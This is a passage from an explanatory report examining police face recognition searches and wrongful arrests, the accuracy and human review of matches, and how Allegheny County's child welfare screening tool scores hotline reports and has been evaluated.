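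Cases also become known through wrongful arrests and lawsuits, and an officer who gets a false candidate, calls the employer and drops the lead produces neither. Nobody has counted these officers. Without their cases, nobody can tell whether 15 to 18 arrests in nearly eight years reflect a common habit of deferring to the software or rare failures by officers who usually catch its mistakes. Nor can anyone compare officers who saw a high score with officers who saw a low one.

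The lawsuits are unlikely to fill this gap, because the legal question is whether police had enough evidence for an arrest. Lipps's lawyers say that the Fargo detective failed to make the necessary checks after he received her name, and the city says that investigators also used other methods. A jury could decide between these accounts without learning whether the detective would have treated a name from a telephone tip differently.

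## The case that a match is a sound lead and the failure is in the police work

Police forces, the British Home Office and the biometrics industry mostly accept that the wrongful arrests should not have happened, but they blame the officers, not the software. In their view, a face search, like a tip line, quickly gives detectives a name to look into. Some names will be wrong, and ordinary police work is supposed to find out which. They argue that banning the software because some officers skip that work would punish the officers who do it.

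The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida database and is a defendant in Robert Dillon's lawsuit, makes this argument in its own defense. It told ABC News that search results are never "matches" and that an officer must establish probable cause "through independent means" (Hipos and Yu, 2026, *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest*). The office called the arrest "a people problem", according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, and pointed to an agreement that required Jacksonville Beach to have its officers trained before they used the system. The office has an obvious interest in this account, which would leave only the officer liable. But its sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, also chairs the National Sheriffs' Association's working group on face recognition, and other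 sheriffs probably share the view.

T.K. Waters of Jacksonville, whose office ran the search that produced Dillon's name, makes this case. In an interview for Action News Jax's *AI, Wrong Guy*, he spoke of throwing out anyone who offered a hit as probable cause.

The British government takes the same position in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), which calls a match "only ever one piece of intelligence" for the investigating officer to consider alongside the other evidence. Biometric Update, a trade publication, put the same conclusion more harshly when it called the run of arrests in Jacksonville "a police problem".

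### Did the officers break the rules?

Jacksonville Beach had told its officers in writing that a search result was only a lead, and most of the uncorroborated arrests that The Washington Post found violated the departments' own policies. Jacksonville police arrested a man whose Facebook pictures a predator had copied. The search result was correct, because the pictures were of him, so only further police work could have cleared him.

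Elsewhere, the police had no rule to break. Fargo admits it had no written policy on face recognition, and the Reno officer testified that accepting a casino's match was normal practice.

The rule's requirements are also unclear. The Pinellas office says the Jacksonville Beach officer relied solely on the fact that Dillon appeared in the search results. But the officer also had an identification from a photo lineup. Dillon's lawsuit describes one witness who picked him, while the police report cited by Action News Jax mentions two. The officer could have believed that a lineup identification was the independent evidence the rule required. Prosecutors took a similar view of the two lineup identifications in Jalil Richardson's case.

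The agencies also rely on one another to catch mistakes. The Pinellas office leaves the checking to the investigating officer. When asked about Dillon, Jacksonville Beach police said that whether to go ahead with a warrant was solely up to the state attorney's office.

Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, proposes a clearer test, which is to take the software's suggestion out of the file and ask what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. According to Dillon's lawsuit, nothing would have connected him to the crime, because the witness saw his photograph only after the search had produced it. By this test, the defenders are right that police work failed in his case, but the test is stricter than the one Florida's police and prosecutors seem to have applied.

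### What police would do without face searches

At least 20 US jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Vermont, have banned police use of the technology, according to Dillon's lawsuit as reported by News From The States. Defenders of face searches reply that a ban would not end mistaken identifications. A detective with a picture of an unknown suspect would instead circulate it to colleagues, publish it, or have a witness look through mugshots. These methods also depend on judging resemblance, which people do badly. Error rates reached 32.5% and 34% on two standard tests in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, according to a February 2026 article by researchers in The Conversation.

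This is a fair point about accuracy, but the older methods involve far fewer faces. A witness can look through perhaps a few hundred mugshots, mostly of local people. The Florida database holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's license photographs. A search can find a closer lookalike than a witness could, and it can match someone like Dillon, whom no one in the town would have thought of because he had no connection to it.

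Speed is a more convincing advantage. The British factsheet describes an assault on a woman in her home, after which police used a face search to identify a suspect within 10 minutes and arrested a man within 24 hours. Police also used such searches to identify 127 suspects after the riots of August 2024. In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police began testing a phone app that compares a person in front of an officer with about a million custody photographs. In *Facial recognition tech now on police phones*, Commander Nick John told LBC that this takes 25 seconds "as opposed to possibly several hours". The government chose which successes to describe, the commander gave an estimate, and neither gave a count of the searches that wasted time on the wrong person.

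### The arrests credited to live cameras

The most impressive numbers come from live face recognition in London, where cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the cameras with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, over a quarter of them for offenses involving violence against women and girls. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that by April 2026 there had been more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and police had charged or cautioned more than 1,400 people. By November the number of arrests was over 2,500.

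In Croydon, south London, police tested facial recognition cameras fixed to lampposts and buildings from October 2025 to March 2026. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces and contributed to 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of operation, with a single false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that crime in the area fell 10.5% from the year before.

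The arrests are real, but the fall in crime is weak evidence for the cameras. The comparison is between one area and itself a year earlier, and the cameras ran in only 24 operations, all of which also put extra police on the street. Some of the people arrested would presumably have been caught anyway, and nobody knows how many. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Local arrest counts can mislead too. Suffolk police reported four arrests from three operations in August 2026, but two came during a deployment in which the system produced no alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

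Other forces have made far fewer arrests for the money they spent. Police in Wales spent more than £3.5 million over seven years and made 93 arrests, or about £38,000 per arrest, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. The British Transport Police spent over £320,000 on a six-month trial at London railway stations in which alerts led to no arrests, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

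Even London's success is weak evidence about searches like the one that produced Dillon's name. Police use live cameras to find people they have already identified, and an officer can check an alert by talking to the person. A search after a crime produces a possible name for someone unknown, and even if the face is right, police still have to establish who committed the crime.

### How accurate the best algorithms are

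The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the leading independent tests of face recognition. In its one-to-many test, an algorithm searches for a face in a collection of up to 12 million people. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the French company whose algorithms the Florida database uses, announced in August that it ranked first in the latest results for every type of mugshot search, including the largest. It also said it had cut its errors on border and visa pictures by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. It did not give the error rates behind its rankings. The researchers in The Conversation reported that, as of February, the 16 leading algorithms each missed fewer than 1% of the people they should have found, with false positives held at 0.3%.

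In this kind of test, a false positive rate of 0.3% means that about three in every 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database still return a match. Suppose this rate held for detectives' searches, and the culprit had an even chance of being in the database. Out of 1,000 searches, about 495 would find the culprit, and one or two would return a stranger because the culprit was not in the database. A match would then be right more than 99% of the time.

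Real searches differ from the test in two important ways. The first is picture quality. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautions that the low error rates come from "mostly excellent" mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Dillon's probe image was apparently a cell phone picture of a screen. When police search after a crime, they often have nothing better than a CCTV still. According to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), the Metropolitan Police build their live watchlists mainly from custody photographs because CCTV stills are not accurate enough.

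The other difference is the threshold. NIST distinguishes identification, in which the software reports only faces above a threshold, from investigation, in which the threshold is zero, so the search always returns somebody, and a person looks through the most similar faces. The 0.3% rate applies to identification, not investigation.

British test results need the same care. The factsheet reports that the national database search finds the right person 99% of the time, but only if that person is in the database. For live cameras, it gives a worst-case false alert rate of 1 in 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000 images, and adds that they have done far better in practice. The Florida database is about 4,000 times larger than that watchlist. At that worst-case rate per comparison, each search of it would return about 0.7 false candidates on average, so a rate that seems tiny for live cameras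 would be a serious problem there.

Accuracy also varies between groups, though less than it used to. The researchers in The Conversation put the leading algorithms' false positive rates below 0.5% for non-white faces, still slightly higher than for white faces. In London, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

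### Fifteen arrests out of how many searches?

Defenders of face searches can also argue that the known failures are extremely rare. The ACLU lists 15 wrongful arrests in the United States since 2019, and police have run a very large number of searches in that time. Nobody has counted the searches, but 221 agencies have access to the Florida database alone. The number of wrongful arrests is also uncertain, and Dillon's attorneys put it at more than two dozen, according to News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026).

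If American police had searched only as often as British police did in 2024, they would have made about two million searches since February 2019. Fifteen wrongful arrests would then be about one for every 130,000 searches.

But most searches never lead to an arrest, so they give an officer no chance to arrest the wrong person. If one search in 50 leads to an arrest, which is a guess, the two million searches would produce 40,000 arrests, and 15 wrongful ones would be about 1 in 2,700. If the public also hears of only one wrongful arrest in ten, the rate rises to about 1 in 270. All of these rates are compatible with what is known, and someone reassured by 1 in 130,000 may not be reassured by 1 in 270.

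Many cases probably stay hidden, because a wrongful arrest usually becomes known when the person can prove an alibi and find a lawyer. Some of the people in the known cases had unusually good alibis. Dillon, Richardson, Kimberlee Williams and Angela Lipps all lived hundreds of miles from the crimes, and Richardson also had his time cards. There is no reason to think that the software picks only people who live far away, and a lookalike who lives a few streets from the crime and spent that evening alone at home has no such proof.

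### What the Western Australian trial shows about error rates

Police in Western Australia scanned crowds with live cameras in a trial from June to October 2026. Partway through, they reported eight incorrect alerts among more than 905,000 faces, a rate of 0.0009%. The cameras had produced 209 alerts by then, so 3.8% of the alerts were wrong. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* now reports nine incorrect alerts for the whole trial, a rate it gives as 0.00065%. Those nine were 3.1% of all alerts in the trial.

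| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, update during the trial | 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

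Both percentages are correct. The share of faces measures how likely the cameras are to flag a shopper by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert needs the share of alerts, because nearly everyone counted in the share of faces walked past without setting off an alert.

The railway trial has the lowest error rate per face scanned in the table, although its only alert was wrong. One false alert is too few to judge a system by, but it shows how a force could report an excellent rate after a trial that produced no correct alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) similarly lists a London session, in Cricklewood, with a false alert rate of 0.028%, although one of its six alerts was false.

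Still, the share of alerts is low in London and in Western Australia, and an officer there would be right to take an alert seriously. Western Australian police also tell officers that an alert alone is not grounds for an arrest. Neither percentage can be applied to a search after a crime, where the pictures are often worse and the database much larger.

### Whether the human checks work

For the defense to hold, reviewers have to catch most false matches, and officers have to follow the instruction to corroborate the rest.

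A rough calculation can compare the effects of human review and independent corroboration. Suppose that searches produce 1,000 false candidates. If reviewers wrongly accept a third of them, which is about the error rate on the face-matching tests, 333 innocent people become suspects. If officers insist on independent evidence in 90% of those cases, and such evidence never points to an innocent person, police arrest about 33 of them. If officers always insist on it, police arrest none, however poor the reviewers are. Corroboration therefore matters more than review, provided that the evidence is independent of the match, unlike a second look at the same two faces.

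The evidence that review works is strongest for live cameras. The London system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. But in February 2024 the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to Biometric Update.

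The record is worse for searches made after a crime. In England, the officers' visual check did not prevent the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police later acknowledged in writing that the arrest may have resulted from bias in the technology, which is hard to reconcile with blaming only the police work. The Home Secretary has asked the police inspectorate to assess how well the British safeguards work. Experiments have also tested whether people judge faces independently of a score.

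Ann Liebschutz, a government affairs specialist, told News4JAX that proper care in obtaining warrants "can eliminate any of these challenges". That is probably true of most of the known arrests, which officers might have avoided by calling an employer or looking at a scar. But it works only if officers take that care when a computer has already given them a name, and in most of the departments The Washington Post reviewed, officers had at times failed to do so.

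## How the Allegheny Family Screening Tool works and why the county defends it

Allegheny County says that its screening tool supplies information and a person decides, which is also what police forces say about face searches. The county has published its statistical methods, its rules and several years of screening figures, so outsiders can check much more of this claim than they can in a police case.

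### One report, from the hotline to the decision

Suppose a teacher calls the hotline because two siblings, aged 5 and 13, keep coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. Pennsylvania first sorts every report into two legal classes. Allegations of abuse or severe neglect fall under Child Protective Services (CPS), and the county must start an investigation within 24 hours. Most other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, fall under General Protective Services (GPS), and the county may close them without investigating. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) explains that the tool scores both classes, but the county uses only the GPS scores in decisions. The county received 15,768 reports in 2017, of which 11,751 were GPS, according to the Allegheny County Department of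 Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

The teacher's report is a GPS report, so a call screener has to assess it. The screener notes the allegation and looks up everyone in the household in the county's data warehouse, which links records from 21 sources. The screener then runs the tool with one click and recommends closing the report, investigating it, or sending someone to the home before choosing, which the county calls a field screen. A supervisor makes the final decision. A typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes to process.

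If the supervisor screens the report in, an investigator visits the family and has 60 days to finish the investigation. The investigator and the courts never see the score. Families can't see it either, according to an Associated Press investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website. The score can therefore affect whether an investigation happens, but it can't directly affect what the investigator concludes.

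The tool gives no score when the county holds only basic details, such as age and address, for everyone on the report. That was true of about 10% of reports in April 2017.

### What the tool predicts

The score forecasts whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates the report. The designers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, began with the wider aim of finding the children at greatest risk of future harm. In *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose removal because deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model, and General Protective Services (GPS) investigations don't produce a meaningful finding on whether maltreatment took place. A removal at least means that people who looked closely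 at the family thought the child was unsafe there.

The weakness of this choice is that a removal depends on the child welfare system as well as on the family. The county answers that removals are "reasonably independent" of its staff, because a judge decides and the parents, the children and the county all have lawyers. But a judge rules only on the cases the county brings. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) accept in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the worry is valid, and they tested the scores against the records of a Pittsburgh children's hospital.

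Under Version 1 of the tool, 3.14% of children whose highest score was 20 had been to the hospital because of a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those whose highest score was 1. For accidental falls, which have less to do with abuse, the figures were much closer, at 5.25% and 3.79%.

The results for Version 2 were less clear. The designers used cancer as a placebo, because a good measure of abuse risk should not predict it. They found no significant link for all children combined. Among non-Black children, however, the odds of a hospital visit for cancer were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports, compared with only 1.60 times for abusive injuries. Some of the correlation between high-risk reports and injuries may therefore reflect factors other than danger at home, such as which families use that hospital.

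### From county records to a score of 1 to 20

For Version 1, the designers built more than 800 variables from records of child welfare cases, jail bookings, juvenile probation, public benefits and mental health or drug treatment, plus the poverty rate of the ZIP code. The variables cover the children, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and other people on the report. Many of them count events in the last 90, 180, 365 or 548 days. In the teacher's case, the tool would count a jail booking the mother had five months ago, even if a busy screener missed it.

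The designers kept 112 of these variables. They found that race added little accuracy as a predictor, and the county left it out. The county acknowledges that other variables, such as criminal history, correlate with race.

The model multiplies each variable x by a weight b and adds up the results:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

An S-shaped curve then turns z into a probability between 0 and 1. The 2017 report describes a probit model, in which the curve is the cumulative normal distribution. The county's 2019 documents describe logistic regression, in which the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The two methods usually rank people in nearly the same order. The designers estimated the weights from about 77,000 records whose outcomes they already knew. Each record covered one child on one report between April 2010 and April 2014.

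Version 2 sets its weights using a method called LASSO, which balances how well the weights fit past data against a penalty proportional to |b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|, where each b is the weight of one variable. A variable that improves the fit by less than its penalty gets a weight of zero, which removes it from the model. Of 451 candidate variables, 126 remained.

In the last step, the designers rank all the child records by predicted risk and divide them into 20 equal groups. A score of 20 means that the child is in the top 5% for predicted risk, and a 1 means the bottom 5%. The score is a rank, not a probability, so a 20 does not mean a 100% chance of removal, just as a match score of 93 does not mean a 93% chance that police have the right man. In the 2017 report, only 22.3% of the cases in the tool's highest-risk category, which held about a quarter of all reports, led to foster care within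 two years.

The designers measure accuracy by how often a child who was later removed has a higher score than one who wasn't. Guessing would give 50%. They first reported about 77% for Version 1, but they had allowed siblings to be split between the training and test data, which inflated the result. The county later lowered the figure to 70%. Version 2 reached 76%, so it still ranks the wrong child higher about a quarter of the time. Its accuracy was 74% for Black children and 77% for others.

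### Why the screener sees only the highest score

The tool scores every child in the household, including those the caller never mentioned. County staff had told the designers that the label of "victim" was somewhat arbitrary and that they had to assess all the children on a report anyway. But the supervisor makes one decision for the whole report, so the screener sees only the highest score. If the 5-year-old scores 16 and the 13-year-old scores 12, the screen shows 16, because an average would understate the risk to the 5-year-old.

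Using the highest score among the children also raises a household's score, especially in large families. If each child had a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, and siblings' scores were unrelated, a household with three children would have a 39% chance that at least one child scored that high. Siblings share much of their history, so the real effect is smaller, but it is visible in the county's figures. The scale is designed so that 15% of child records score 18 to 20, but 24% of reports fell into Version 2's high-risk category.

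### Three displays and their defaults

The screener sees one of three displays. For most reports, it is the score on a bar that runs from green to red, with no recommendation. If the score is 18 or more and the household has a child below a certain age, the words "High-Risk Protocol" replace the score and the software sets the decision to screen in. Only a supervisor can override this, and must give a written reason. For low scores in households without young children, the label is "Low-Risk Protocol" and the default is to screen out. Staff can override that too and, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, don't need a supervisor's approval.

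The county has changed the cut-offs, which is why published accounts disagree.

| In force | Default is to screen in | Default is to screen out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal score of 18 or more | None |
| November 2018 to October 2019 | 18 or more, with a child of 16 or younger | Below 11, with all children 12 or older |
| From October 2019, and still in April 2024 | 18 or more, with a child under 16 | 12 or below, with all children 7 or older |

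The last row is based on the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' April 2024 paper, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. The change from "16 or younger" to "under 16" may be loose wording, since the 2019 methodology report uses both for the same rule. The ACLU of Florida gives the low-risk rule as a score below 11 with no child under 7, which combines the 2018 score limit with the 2019 age limit. The later low-risk rule covers many more families. In the teacher's example, the screen would have shown a number for a score of 10 under either rule, because of the 5-year-old. Without that child, it would have shown a recommendation to close the report.

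### Versions since 2016

Version 1, which began in August 2016, forecast whether each child would be removed from home and whether, if the county closed the first report, the hotline would receive a new one within two years. The screener saw the higher of the two scores. The designers dropped the second forecast from Version 2, partly because a high score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling. They also worried that it overrepresented Black children, since racial disproportion is greatest at the stage when people call the hotline.

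Version 2 followed in late 2018. It left out public benefits and most mental health data because the way the county recorded them had changed. It added birth records and, at the screeners' request, the allegation. The designers had originally left the allegation out, reasoning that the screener could judge the present complaint while the tool estimated the longer-term risk. The county updated the model again in January 2019, and Version 3 came into use that July.

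Justice Department civil rights lawyers were examining the tool's possible effects on people with disabilities in early 2023, according to the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023). The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described it as in use at the end of October 2026, and the county has announced no withdrawal. According to the page, staff use the score alongside their own expertise to decide whether to open an investigation, provide services or offer less intrusive support. The page also describes the score as the likelihood of "harm", although the technical reports define it as the likelihood of removal. The latest published cut-offs date from April 2024, so the current ones may differ.

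### The county's case

Before August 2016, screeners had access to a large set of records but had no guidance on how to weigh them and too little time to read them all. Vaithianathan and colleagues give the example of a father's recent criminal record, which might count in one family's case and go unnoticed in another's. Erin Dalton, the department's director, argued in comments carried by the NCJA, a criminal justice association, that nobody should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year on very imperfect information.

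An episode from late 2017 shows what the county fears. The screeners were short of staff and facing more calls than usual, so they began sorting reports into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious based on the allegation alone, before running the tool. Some reports in the last group waited a week or two before someone ran the tool and found they were high-risk. The county discovered this by luck and now monitors how long reports wait.

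The county also says that screeners working without the tool closed one in four of the highest-risk reports and investigated almost half of the lowest-risk ones. The first figure matches the designers' 2017 report, but the second doesn't. The table compares that report's figures with the county's later ones for Version 1.

| Category | Share of reports | Led to foster care within two years | Screened in before the tool | Screened in under Version 1 |
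|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1.8% | 24% | 31% |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% | 36% | 42% |
| High | 27% | 8.9% | 49% | 47% |
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 22.3% | 75% | 61% |

By these figures, unaided screeners investigated 24% of low-risk reports, half the rate the county quotes. The county may have defined lowest risk more narrowly. Either way, the screeners investigated the riskiest category three times as often as the safest, so their decisions were far from random.

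The comparison in the last two columns, where screeners seem to have sorted reports less well once they had the tool, is unfair to the tool. The designers calculated the earlier scores from complete records, while the live tool had to use whatever staff had entered by the time of the call. Rittenhouse and colleagues avoided much of this problem by rescoring old and new reports with the same later version, and found that the tool had raised the rate of investigation mainly for the highest-risk reports, as the county intended.

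The tool identified reports that led to foster care better than a simpler rule the designers tested. The rule flagged every report involving someone who had been the subject of at least two others in the past year. It selected 21% of reports, and 15% of those led to foster care within two years. Of the 21% of reports with the highest scores, 27% did.

The county also argues that the tool has made screening fairer. Before the launch, the county investigated reports involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points. The overall gap later widened again, but the improvement lasted for the highest-risk reports. Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract to the county, which they disclose. The researchers also cite a randomized trial of a similar score in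 Colorado, by Grimon and Mills, in which giving workers access to the score reduced the number of children hospitalized for injuries. The trial is better evidence than any before-and-after comparison, but the Colorado score had no high-risk default like Allegheny's, so the result may not apply to Allegheny.

### The Stanford evaluation

The county paid Stanford University $310,000 for an outside evaluation. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children on GPS reports from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. They left out the first four months after the launch, when the tool gave a score only if a child on the report already had a county record, a rule that excluded many babies. They looked for breaks in the monthly trends and, separately, adjusted for changes in the kinds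 of families that callers reported.

They counted an investigation as accurate if the county then took further action, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. Closing a report was accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. The main findings were mixed:

- Investigations became more accurate, though the gain partly faded. For Black children it faded until no significant improvement remained.
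- Closures became slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged 4 to 6.
- The share of children whom the county investigated had been falling, and the tool largely stopped the fall.
- Among 11 screeners who handled enough reports in both periods, decisions became no more consistent from one screener to another.

The county presents the third finding as proof that the tool did not increase investigations, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out that the rate might have kept falling without it. The fourth finding is awkward for the county because inconsistency was one of its main reasons for wanting a tool. However, with only 11 screeners, the study may have been too small to detect a real improvement.

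According to the county's figures, screeners sent 45.5% of reports to investigation in the year starting December 2014, before the tool, and 41.4% under Version 1. The share of investigations that led to services rose from 34.3% to 39.1%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 15.6 families receiving services per 100 reports before the tool and 16.2 after it. The county therefore helped about the same share of families with fewer investigations, which would be a benefit if the tool was the cause. Investigators did not know the scores, so they can't have opened cases just to agree with them.

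It is harder to say whether the tool was the cause, because the study had no control group. The county had decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons. When it introduced the tool, it also gave screeners a larger role in recommending decisions and changed the rule that required a field screen when a child under 7 was present, so that it applied only to children under 4. The second change probably explains some of the worse results for children aged 4 to 6. The measure of accuracy also favors Version 1, because the designers had trained that version partly to predict new reports.

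A second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), added a comparison with CPS reports, which the tool can't affect because the county investigates them all. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarizes the results. The chance that an investigation led to an open case fell by 20% for GPS reports but also by 18.4% for CPS reports, so other changes explain nearly all of the drop. The earlier rise in this measure did not last. Removals within six months fell significantly after GPS reports and not after CPS reports, but that alone does not show the two trends differed. Most of the later period was also during the pandemic.

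### How far staff stay in charge

The county argues that its staff do not defer blindly to the tool, since they often disagree with it. Under Version 1, they screened out 39% of the reports marked "mandatory". The county also cites how they acted when a fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. In a February 2017 survey, half of the screeners said they were confident in the tool's ability to assess risk, and only 11% said they always used it. Less reassuringly, more than 60% said they rarely or never searched the records further when the score was high. Most of them explained that they had already searched the records or that the score drew on the same ones.

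The county sees some of this disagreement as a problem. In its 2019 *Frequently-Asked Questions*, it complained that the defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model" and said it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. Many of the overrides involved older children who had long histories with child welfare, but whose reports did not seem like abuse or neglect to the screeners. The county pointed to the hospital data as evidence that these teenagers were in real danger, including from self-harm, and suggested that they might need help from outside the child welfare system.

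## Do people judge faces differently when they are shown a score?

Police forces that use face searches rely on a person to check each match before anyone acts on it. The reviewer can wrongly accept a match because two strangers look too alike to tell apart, or because the reviewer could have seen the difference but went along with the computer. Only the second error is automation bias. To separate the two, researchers have to find out how people judge the same faces when they don't know the computer's answer.

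### How well people review a candidate list

Australia's passport office uses face recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software compares the applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders, and a staff member reviews the closest faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated this task with real passport photographs. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million images and returned the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the eight faces so that the order gave no clues, and asked people to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

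The 48 untrained participants were right 47.6% of the time, and the 24 passport staff, who make about 60 such checks a day, were right 48.1% of the time. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, reached 69.1%. Answering "not there" every time would never catch a fraud, but it would have been right 50% of the time, because half of the lists did not include the applicant. The first two groups scored below that because they often picked a stranger.

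Accuracy among the passport office's staff ranged from 20% to 85% and had no relation to years of service. In an earlier experiment at the same office (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*), officers compared photo ID cards with the people who presented them. They accepted 14% of the cards that showed somebody else.

The specialists did better because they picked fewer wrong faces, the kind of mistake that can lead to a wrongful arrest. They missed the right face about as often as everyone else. There were only seven specialists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and the researchers could not tell whether training had made them better or whether people with a talent for the work had stayed in it.

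The adult applicants' two photographs were taken nearly ten years apart on average, which helps explain why people overlooked the right face. That gap can't explain the mistakes on lists where the applicant was missing. White and colleagues attribute those mistakes to the software, which could search a very large database for lookalikes, whereas earlier researchers had picked them by hand from small collections. The software's search may also explain why participants did slightly worse on white applicants than on others, the reverse of what such studies usually find. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more faces to choose from when it looked for someone resembling a white applicant.

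### Why a stricter threshold leaves harder mistakes

Raising the threshold discards the lowest-scoring false matches, so the reviewer sees fewer false matches, but those that remain are between the strangers who look most alike.

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder the review becomes. They ran nearly nine million comparisons between passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, using four commercial algorithms. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These four thresholds divided the false matches into lower, medium and higher security bands. From each band, they took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people, which should be the hardest in the band. They added three pairs that each showed the same person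 on different days.

The reviewers were 801 volunteers without training in face comparison. Each judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm, with no time limit, on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The researchers told them nothing about the algorithm's decisions, so any mistakes reflect the difficulty of the faces rather than deference to the algorithm.

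Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lower band, about 10% in the medium band and 21% in the higher band. Mistakes more than doubled between the lower and higher bands, but detection fell only from 91.5% to 79%, not by more than half as Edakoth and colleagues write. Reviewers also accepted only 67% of the true matches, even though every true match had a higher score than any false one.

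The four algorithms were about equally accurate, yet in the higher band reviewers wrongly accepted about 17% of one algorithm's false matches and 29% of another's. The researchers suggest that police and other buyers should consider how easily people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, as well as how many it makes. That seems sensible, but each figure is based on three pairs of faces, so one unusually similar pair could account for much of the gap. The large number of reviewers evens out differences between people but doesn't make up for the small number of faces.

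A stricter threshold is still worth having. The rough calculation below applies the reviewers' error rates to a million comparisons between different people. It assumes that pairs scoring above the one-in-a-million threshold are no harder to judge than those just below it.

| False match rate at the threshold | False matches sent to a reviewer | Share the reviewer wrongly accepts | False matches left after review |
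|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 9% | about 88 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 11% | about 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 21% | about 2 |

Going from the loosest threshold to the strictest cuts the mistakes that remain after human review from about 88 to 2. But the threshold and the review are not independent checks, because the false matches that get past the software are also the ones people are most likely to accept. An officer who learns that a match has passed both checks, even with a strict threshold, may wrongly assume that they are independent.

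The assumption about the highest scores probably overestimates how accurate reviewers are. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse above the one-in-a-million threshold, but they had too few photographs to find enough such pairs. A search of Florida's 38.5 million images would produce about 38 such pairs. The best lookalike in a database of that size would probably be a closer match than any pair of strangers in the experiment.

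### What happens when the computer has already answered

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people a computer's answer on the screen with each pair of faces. They modeled the task on electronic passport gates, where an official supervises software that has already compared the traveler with the passport. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which 195 showed the same person and 15 showed two different people. Each pair was labeled "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved.

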